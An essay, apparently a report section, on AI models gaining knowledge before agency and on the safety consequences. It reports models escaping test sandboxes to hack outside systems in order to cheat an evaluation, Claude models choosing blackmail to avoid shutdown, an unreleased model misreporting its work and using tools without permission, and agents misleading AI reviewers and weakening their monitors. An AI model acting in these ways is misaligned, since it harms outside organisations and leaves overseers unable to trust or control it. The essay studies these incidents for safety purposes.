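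AISI's results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach its "Critical" level for cyber risk. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It can also qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The second route depends on agency almost by definition, so a model with expert knowledge of hacking could still fail to qualify that way if it lost track of what it was doing during long attacks.

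### The solved mathematical problems of 2026

The change in mathematics was even more abrupt. In the summer of 2025, the best models matched the strongest high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. The previous record for a whole year was four. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, on November 20.

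At the start of August, OpenAI published solutions, found by an internal version of Astra, to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, puts the token cost at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) takes this to mean less than $2,000 per problem, and notes that OpenAI didn't reveal how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems OpenAI tried. The failures included the Millennium Prize problems, one of which OpenAI's 10,000 agents solved about a month later.

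On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic announced on the same day that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. If both companies reached this result at about the same time, a general improvement in models is a more likely cause than one company's secret method, although one may have hurried to publish because of the other.

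Some of the suddenness comes from how people publish and count results. OpenAI released hundreds of solutions in one day, and many open problems are so obscure that nobody has worked on them for years. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on a website listing the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of these had been solved years earlier, but nobody had updated the list. Neither batch releases nor obscure problems can account for djbinder's count, which covers six months and gives priority to the problems mathematicians discuss most.

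Heavy computing on each problem can't explain most of the October results. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, or very roughly $100 to $1,000, which rules out anything like a team of 10,000 agents. If the failed attempts cost about the same, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million. OpenAI can easily afford that, which suggests that a model of the same ability could have produced these results as soon as someone tried it on enough problems.

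There is also some direct evidence that models use stored knowledge. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper on curvature, and another mathematician had extended the work in a second paper. Both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as they could be. Sauer remarked that mathematicians have only a few tricks each and apply them again and again. A language model has read about everybody's tricks, and once it can follow a long argument to the end, it can try them on thousands of problems.

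This is probably the best real example of the overhang argument, but it is only one mathematician's account, and Sauer also called the solutions deeply creative. The proof about fluid motion looks less like the reuse of a familiar trick. Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems*, reports that mathematicians found it nearly incomprehensible. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, single cases that break a rule, so the models were mostly constructing general arguments. That takes both persistence over many steps and mathematical insight, and the public results don't show how much of the improvement came from each.

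Solving many problems at once also doesn't immediately give anyone much new power. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some to follow if mathematicians understood the ideas behind them.

### Knowledge that agents still can't use

The models' stored knowledge did not all become useful at about the same time, as it should have if a general gain in agency had made it usable. The models that lost money in Andon Labs' businesses knew a great deal about marketing, and the agents that chose poor laboratory experiments knew the biology they needed.

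AISI's work on computing budgets suggests why. Extra tokens helped most where an agent could check its own work by running code or trying an attack, and little where feedback was weak. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. An agent can't test a marketing plan quickly, as it can a break-in or a formal proof.

The grid therefore needs a separate horizon for each field. An agent may be at level 8 in computer security and level 2 in running a business, even with nearly complete knowledge of both. The next abrupt change is most likely in a field that models already know well and where someone finds a fast, cheap way to check results. In drug research, for example, an automated laboratory that returned results overnight could cause such a change.

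## How the order changed which dangers received attention

AI companies wrote their first rules for dangerous models in 2023 and early 2024, when models could explain a lot of biology but rarely finished a task that takes a person ten minutes. The companies had to guess which abilities would become dangerous first. Over the following years, attention moved from runaway agents to harmful answers and then back to agents, though the worry about agents had changed.

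### From runaway agents to harmful answers

Most writing on catastrophic AI risk before 2020 concerned a system that pursues a goal and escapes human control. In a May 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, the law professor Peter Salib and a co-author trace this concern to two premises. The first is a strong form of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, in which an AI's goal is like a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for people. The second is that gathering resources, deceiving rivals and staying switched on help with almost any goal. In one version of Bostrom's best-known example, nobody wants to hurt anyone, but an AI that has made exactly a million paperclips can't be certain it counted correctly, so it turns the solar system into machinery for recounting them.

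Researchers were already writing about misuse. Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in 2018, and a year later OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, partly because people might use it to write fake news. Language models then made such worries much more prominent. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind sorted 21 risks into six groups, including false information and malicious use. None of the groups concerned a system that escapes control. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments signed a declaration that named both misuse and unintended problems of control, but singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as special concerns.

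Part of the reason was probably practical. Testers could ask a chat model for dangerous instructions and grade the answer, or run uplift studies. Tests of agents were less informative because agents at the time failed at nearly everything.

### Which abilities triggered safeguards

Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic risks in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on them. Each framework lists abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company plans to apply when a model has them.

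| Date | Company | Autonomy and misalignment | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Self-replication triggers stronger safeguards | No threshold |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | "Model autonomy" is a tracked risk | Part of model autonomy |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Autonomy counts as a misuse risk | Two thresholds |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Self-replication only prompts more testing | Threshold added |
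| April 2025 | OpenAI | Long-range autonomy and replication become research topics | Tracked separately |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | New level for stealth and situational awareness | Shares a category with misalignment |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Threshold revised |

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* would have tightened safeguards for any model able to replicate and adapt on its own, the ability that ARC Evals had tested. In the policy's change log (2026), Anthropic explains that it wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. By October 2024, it had decided that this ability, at the level it first considered, didn't justify the stronger safeguards.

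OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) for the first time since December 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The new version splits model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement can still trigger safeguards. OpenAI moved the other two, self-replication and long-range autonomy (carrying out something like a cyberattack without human direction), to a list for further research because it thought the accounts of how they would cause harm were still too immature. It also dropped persuasion, which didn't fit its definition of severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

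Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024, a model reached the autonomy threshold if it could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. Google said it was worried about what bad actors might do with such a model, and left AI systems that act against people to a later version. The February 2025 version addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its developers didn't intend (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, 2025). Seven months later, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the framework would also cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. The same update added harmful manipulation, soon after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework.

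One new level in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies when a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher calls this arguably the most important of the new levels to get right, but finds the definition vague and can't tell which tests Google would use.

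Anthropic and OpenAI gave general autonomy less weight just as agents were becoming useful. A likely reason is that they had begun to worry about a different kind of agent. The early thresholds fit a model that escapes and survives on rented computers, whereas the newer ones fit a model working inside an AI company. Anthropic's 2026 policy covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Such a system might manipulate its successors' training or the evidence about their safety.

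All three companies now have a threshold for automated AI research, but they define it differently. One of Google's levels is full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost. OpenAI's highest level includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of progress. If computation and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate means two such gains in one year, or 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic added that a steady overall pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Models could therefore do a large share of the research without crossing that threshold.

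The companies came close to their thresholds in roughly the order in which models gained the abilities. Anthropic introduced its first stronger safeguards in May 2025, in response to the risk that models would help with biological weapons. A month later, OpenAI prepared for models that might reach its "High" level in biology. More than a year after that, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. That level requires a model to be able to attack well-defended systems largely by itself.

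Poor agency had also served as a safeguard. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI accepts a model's inability to act autonomously as one possible argument that it won't cause severe harm by itself. This argument weakens as agents improve. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for AI research, but wrote that crossing it was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that ruling it out depended on more subjective assessments than the company would like. It published a separate report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage.

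### The international reports of 2025 and 2026

The international safety reports changed less. The January 2025 and 2026 editions, both chaired by Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society. Both list loss of control under malfunctions. In 2025 the experts broadly agreed that existing systems couldn't cause it, but disagreed widely about how likely it was in the next several years.

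A year later the experts still thought existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, but they gave agents more attention. They warned that people have less chance to step in before harm occurs when an agent fails, and that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Agents are also more prominent in the 2026 edition partly because it has a narrower scope, with no separate chapters on privacy, copyright or the environment. Both editions came too early to cover the incidents that did most to draw attention back to agents.

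### Agents that left their tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models did this to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI had weakened the models' usual refusals because the evaluation was meant to measure their hacking skills. The day before this disclosure, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

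People had a chance to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 about agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The agents also got into other outside systems, including those of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

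Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had compromised real systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. These models therefore didn't have to break out, and they may have mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. Such incidents are evidently rare, but developers run so many tests that rare failures will still happen.

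In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model with both strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring, but OpenAI closely tracked only the hacking skills. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it acknowledged that its monitoring hadn't covered every run in which models used tools. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and said it would extend its approach beyond the existing framework. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as what it monitors.

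European law may not cover such incidents. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If that exemption includes this kind of testing, the Act does not apply when a developer knows least about a new model.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

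Salib and a co-author argue that language models weaken the classic case for AI risk. A model that learns by imitating people will probably have roughly human goals rather than goals drawn at random from all possible ones. Models also became good at reasoning without turning into single-minded maximisers. But reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go, learned in a similar way and often used strategies that people found strange. Salib and the co-author warn that this training could make a model's goals less human. They add that even human-like AI systems might compete with people for resources, and they propose giving capable systems basic legal rights, such as the right to make contracts, so that those systems have a reason to cooperate.

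Defenders of the classic case for AI risk can reply that chat models were never a test of it, because it concerns systems that pursue goals competently. Several years of fairly harmless chat models are therefore weak evidence about how capable agents will behave.

The Hugging Face incident gives some support to the essay's warning about reinforcement learning. The models took extreme measures for a narrow goal, whereas few people would commit a serious crime for a better test score. But the models were trying to get the answers to a test, which is very different from seeking survival or lasting power.

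### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that highly capable AI would escape human direction. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to take decades to transform the economy because organisations change slowly. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they argue people can limit by restricting what the system can access, monitoring it and auditing its work. They also think people are unlikely to trust a system with important decisions before it has proved reliable on less important ones.

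The OpenAI incident fits this view poorly, because nobody gave the agents the access they used. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy also offers little protection if AI developers are the first and heaviest users of their own agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the remedy was ordinary security work, and OpenAI did respond largely by isolating networks and expanding its monitoring. That answer is fair for 2026, but it will hold only as long as defenders close security gaps faster than agents find them. Results on AISI's simulated networks show that agents are quickly getting better at finding them.

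### Bengio's proposal for AI without goals

Bengio thinks developers should keep the most advanced AI non-agentic. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. The first generates theories that could explain the data, and the second uses them to answer questions with probabilities. An agent pursuing a particular outcome might give different advice to someone likely to prevent it. A Scientist AI should give that person the same answer as anyone else, because its training would reward only accuracy.

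The Scientist AI could also check an agent's actions. Before each action, it would estimate the probability of serious harm, and software would block the action if that probability was above a set limit.

The models of 2023 make the idea of a Scientist AI more believable, since they combined broad knowledge with very little agency. But they also show its main weakness, because the companies that had them spent the next two years turning them into agents, largely for the commercial reasons Branwen had given in 2016. Using a Scientist AI as a guard partly avoids this problem, because companies could keep their agents. But the guard would have to recognise harm that builds up over hundreds of steps that each seem harmless, and the best models still struggle to find the first mistake even when they have the full record of a failed run.

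### Disempowerment without a scheming agent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes a route to catastrophe that doesn't require any single AI system to scheme against people. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A government funded by oil can neglect its citizens more easily than one that depends on their taxes. If AI did most of the work, nearly every government might need its citizens as little as an oil-funded one does. Each step toward that point could look sensible, because a company that kept slow human managers would lose business to one that replaced them with AI.

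This route requires agents that can do whole jobs. A chat assistant still needs an employee to use it, so the years in which models had knowledge but little agency delayed this danger too. Unlike the older scenario, it doesn't require an AI system to pursue goals of its own, and aligning each system better with its owner wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

The best objection is that people would see it coming. They would still own property and vote, and if their AI advisers served them, the advisers would warn them in time to act. If the advisers didn't serve them, the problem would be misaligned AI after all. Kulveit and colleagues' strongest answer is that competition can trap even people who understand the danger, since a country that slows down alone may fall behind. Anthropic gave a similar reason for changing its policy in February 2026. It had previously committed to keeping the risks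 from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, but now says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

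## Whether the delay was useful for safety

For several years, people had models that could explain dangerous work but could rarely finish it alone. The delay made AI safer only if people used the time for safety work that still helps now that agents are capable. Even then, the gain could disappear if popular chatbots attracted so much investment that capable agents arrived sooner or improved faster afterward.

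A rough formula combines these conditions:

net gain = (months of delay × share used well × share that carries over) − (months lost later × worth of a late month)

Suppose the delay lasted 36 months, people used half of it well, and half of that work carried over. That gives nine months of useful work. If time with powerful systems is worth twice as much as earlier time, as Christiano guessed, chatbots cancel the gain if they bring the later stage forward by four and a half months. These figures are only an illustration, but they show how even a long delay could be a net loss for safety.

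### What people built while agents were weak

People used some of the delay for safety work. In 2022, OpenAI described how it trained assistants, and at the end of that year Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. ARC Evals tested agents for the ability to replicate on their own before any of them had it. The UK and US governments announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024.

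The UK institute probably gained the most from the delay. It had almost two and a half years to hire staff and build simulated networks before a model took one over in April 2026. If agents had been that capable in 2023, nobody in government could have measured it.

Some of this work is becoming less useful, though. Kwa and colleagues designed the time horizon when the tasks that agents failed were still short. Timing three people on a one-hour task takes three hours of paid work. Timing them on a 2,000-hour task, about a working year, would take three years of paid work, and the results would take at least a year to arrive.

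Much of the effort also went into chat assistants, because those were the products people were using. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the training against harmful behaviour consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. By the time those models came out in May 2025, two years after AutoGPT, it was already clear that developers wanted agents.

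### From chat training to agents

Claude 4's safety training had been good enough for chat, but it failed in a test that gave the model email access at a fictional company. The model learned that an engineer was having an affair and was about to shut it down. It could accept the shutdown or use the affair to blackmail the engineer. Models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that such behaviour came mainly from a gap in Claude's training, rather than from some part of the training that had rewarded it. When the model met a situation unlike its safety training, it fell back on what it had learned from text and treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story. The model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

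They then tried different ways of closing the gap in Claude Sonnet 4, using three tests of this kind: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Refusing in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with good reasons for refusing | about 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
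| Advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it. Training on them still worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases resembling the tests. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour went back up to 19% when the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely.

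Another drawback of training on cases like the tests was that it lowered the test scores without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so it mostly stopped the tests from revealing misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this kind of training and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

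These results give some reason to think the delay was useful for safety. The most efficient training set contained only chat, so work on chat assistants can carry over to agents if it teaches a model why an action is wrong. But the experiments used older models and fictional tests, and the training may partly have made the model better at recognising tests. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own.

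Anthropic also trained models on documents about its principles and on stories of AI systems behaving well. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and in others the benefit of the documents survived reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar method. A model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The two companies used different documents, models and tests, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they do suggest that the method is sensitive to details nobody understands yet.

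The more recent judgment from inside Anthropic is less hopeful. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgment deserves more weight than the success on three tests because it came seven months later and draws on the company's experience with newer models.

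Lindsey is also worried about a safety method in which researchers read a model's written reasoning to catch bad plans. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers who use this method may therefore have less reasoning to check.

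Testing weak agents, however extensively, could not have settled whether good behaviour carries over to more capable ones. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system could successfully go rogue if it chose to. The agents of 2023 were almost never in such situations because they could complete very few tasks. Their record therefore provides very little evidence about how a system behaves when it could successfully go rogue.

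### The shelved model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse than the previous model in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

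Both faults matter much more in an agent than in a chat assistant. If the retailer's agent falsely says that it compared the old and new databases, the engineer may switch off the old one.

The model is evidence that honesty training doesn't carry over easily from assistants to agents, because OpenAI had years of experience in training assistants to be honest, and a more capable agent was still less honest than the one before. But this is only one model, and the news reports give no test scores and don't establish that the added ability caused the dishonesty. OpenAI also found the problem before release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI needed tests and a standard to reach that conclusion, and developers had created both during the delay.

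The schedule was very tight, though. GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier the same month, and OpenAI had planned to release its successor in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

Anthropic had similar trouble, although it says it has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Opus 4.5. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and the earlier break-ins by its models partly to poor operational security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so this isn't how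 they would normally behave with customers. But the purpose of teaching models good values is to make them behave well even without such safeguards.

### Understanding a value and acting on it

The order of events may also have made it easier to tell models how to behave. Earlier writers worried about how to explain human values to a machine, since even a simple rule such as "don't harm people" has many exceptions. A model trained on novels, court judgments and advice columns has already learned much of what people mean by harm, so developers can describe the behavior they want in English and the model will understand most of it.

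The advice experiment supports this argument. Training on three million tokens was enough to change how Claude behaved, while Llama 3 was trained on about five million times as much text. Such a small amount of text could hardly have taught a model ethics from nothing. The training must have built on what Claude had already learned in pretraining.

evhub (2025), who works on alignment, calls most current language models pretty well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff. evhub would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection over what an average person would. But evhub is also very worried about future models.

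The reply to the argument is that a model can understand a value without acting on it. In the blackmail test, a typical model that chose blackmail first wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail". It called this an ethical grey area and went ahead because its instructions had given it the goal of serving American interests.

A model can evidently learn an accurate description of a good character without fully adopting it, and Anthropic's training hasn't completely closed this gap. After studying the company's principles, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The difference remained in Opus 4.5.

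Models also learn about bad behaviour from text. Their training text includes many science fiction stories in which an AI system fights for its survival, and Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the models learned some of their behaviour from these stories. Because models gained broad knowledge first, they can understand developers' instructions, but they may also imitate the AI systems in such fiction.

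On balance, the argument still looks right about instruction. Correcting a system that already understands the word "blackmail" is surely easier than explaining the idea to a maze-running program. But the correction may not hold when the system is under pressure to finish a job.

### The money that chatbots attracted

Chatbots could earn money from knowledge alone, so companies bought chips and hired researchers before they had working agents. Microsoft, for example, announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out. It would have been harder to raise the same money with an early agent such as AutoGPT. When reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks began to work, much of the hardware was already there.

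So the delay probably sped up what followed, in addition to any effect of models' stored knowledge, but how much is far less clear. Pretraining was already growing very fast before ChatGPT, so investors might have arrived soon anyway. Early spending may also have used up some of what Christiano called dry tinder. The same publicity also helped safety, since governments held their first AI safety summit less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

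Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on another test in which models had no outside tools. This suggests that the new training method was the direct cause, since more money alone should have made models improve faster at everything. Chatbots may still be partly responsible, because they helped pay for the new method.

Agents have since begun to speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America, a METR study in November 2026 suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that both organisations were very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

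In the example at the start of this section, losing four and a half months was enough to cancel the benefit of three years. Chatbots quite plausibly brought capable agents forward by that much, so the case for the delay depends heavily on how much of the safety work carries over.

### Agents as safety researchers

Capable agents can also do safety research, which would make the later months more valuable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in other models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, and revised it based on the scores.

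The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten faults, and also worked on tests the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%. The agents' advantage may come partly from how many attempts they could make, but their methods are still useful to a developer who wants the fault fixed.

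An earlier experiment studied how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. This problem is closer to the long-term worry, because people will be in the weaker model's position if AI becomes more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents did better than human researchers here too. Anthropic reports that the agents ultimately achieved 97% of the possible improvement, which took 800 hours of work by nine agents and cost about $18,000.

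In both experiments, the agents could tell from a score whether they were succeeding. Safety research often has no such score, and agents are less trustworthy without one. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents whose reports convinced reviewers that they had achieved something when they hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer, another AI, had instructions to look for that kind of cheating. Agents that set up their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder reviews.

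*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that research of this kind could persuade a company that a dangerous system was safe, even if no agent tried to sabotage the work. GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a poor choice for such research because it wasn't always honest about what it had done.

For now, agents seem useful for fixing faults that people already know how to measure. METR's attempt to get new tests from AI models suggests that people still have to find most of the faults that nobody has a test for.

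### Twenty months or forty

If the remaining time matters this much, it is worth estimating how long it might be. A 40-hour task takes a person a working week, and a 2,000-hour task takes about a working year. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(2,000 ÷ 40) ≈ 5.6

At the rate since 2024, one doubling every 3.6 months, going from a week to a year takes about 20 months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it takes about 40.

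This calculation extrapolates results from a benchmark of mostly software tasks far beyond the range that anyone has measured well. Nguyen and Fithian found that multiplying the horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard, so the next few doublings could be easier or harder than the last few.

The starting date is also uncertain. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From there, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in spring 2028 at the fast rate and in mid-2030 at the slow one. But the interval Cotra gives for that estimate is so wide that growing from its low end to its high end would take about 13 months even at the fast rate. If AI speeds up research by more than the recent trend already reflects, all of these dates are too late.

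Anthropic noticed the blackmail problem in its Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, and had substantially changed its training by Opus 4.5 in November. At that pace, twenty months would allow about three more rounds of finding and correcting a fault, and forty would allow six or seven. Legislation is slower; the EU's AI Act took about 40 months from the Commission's proposal to entry into force.
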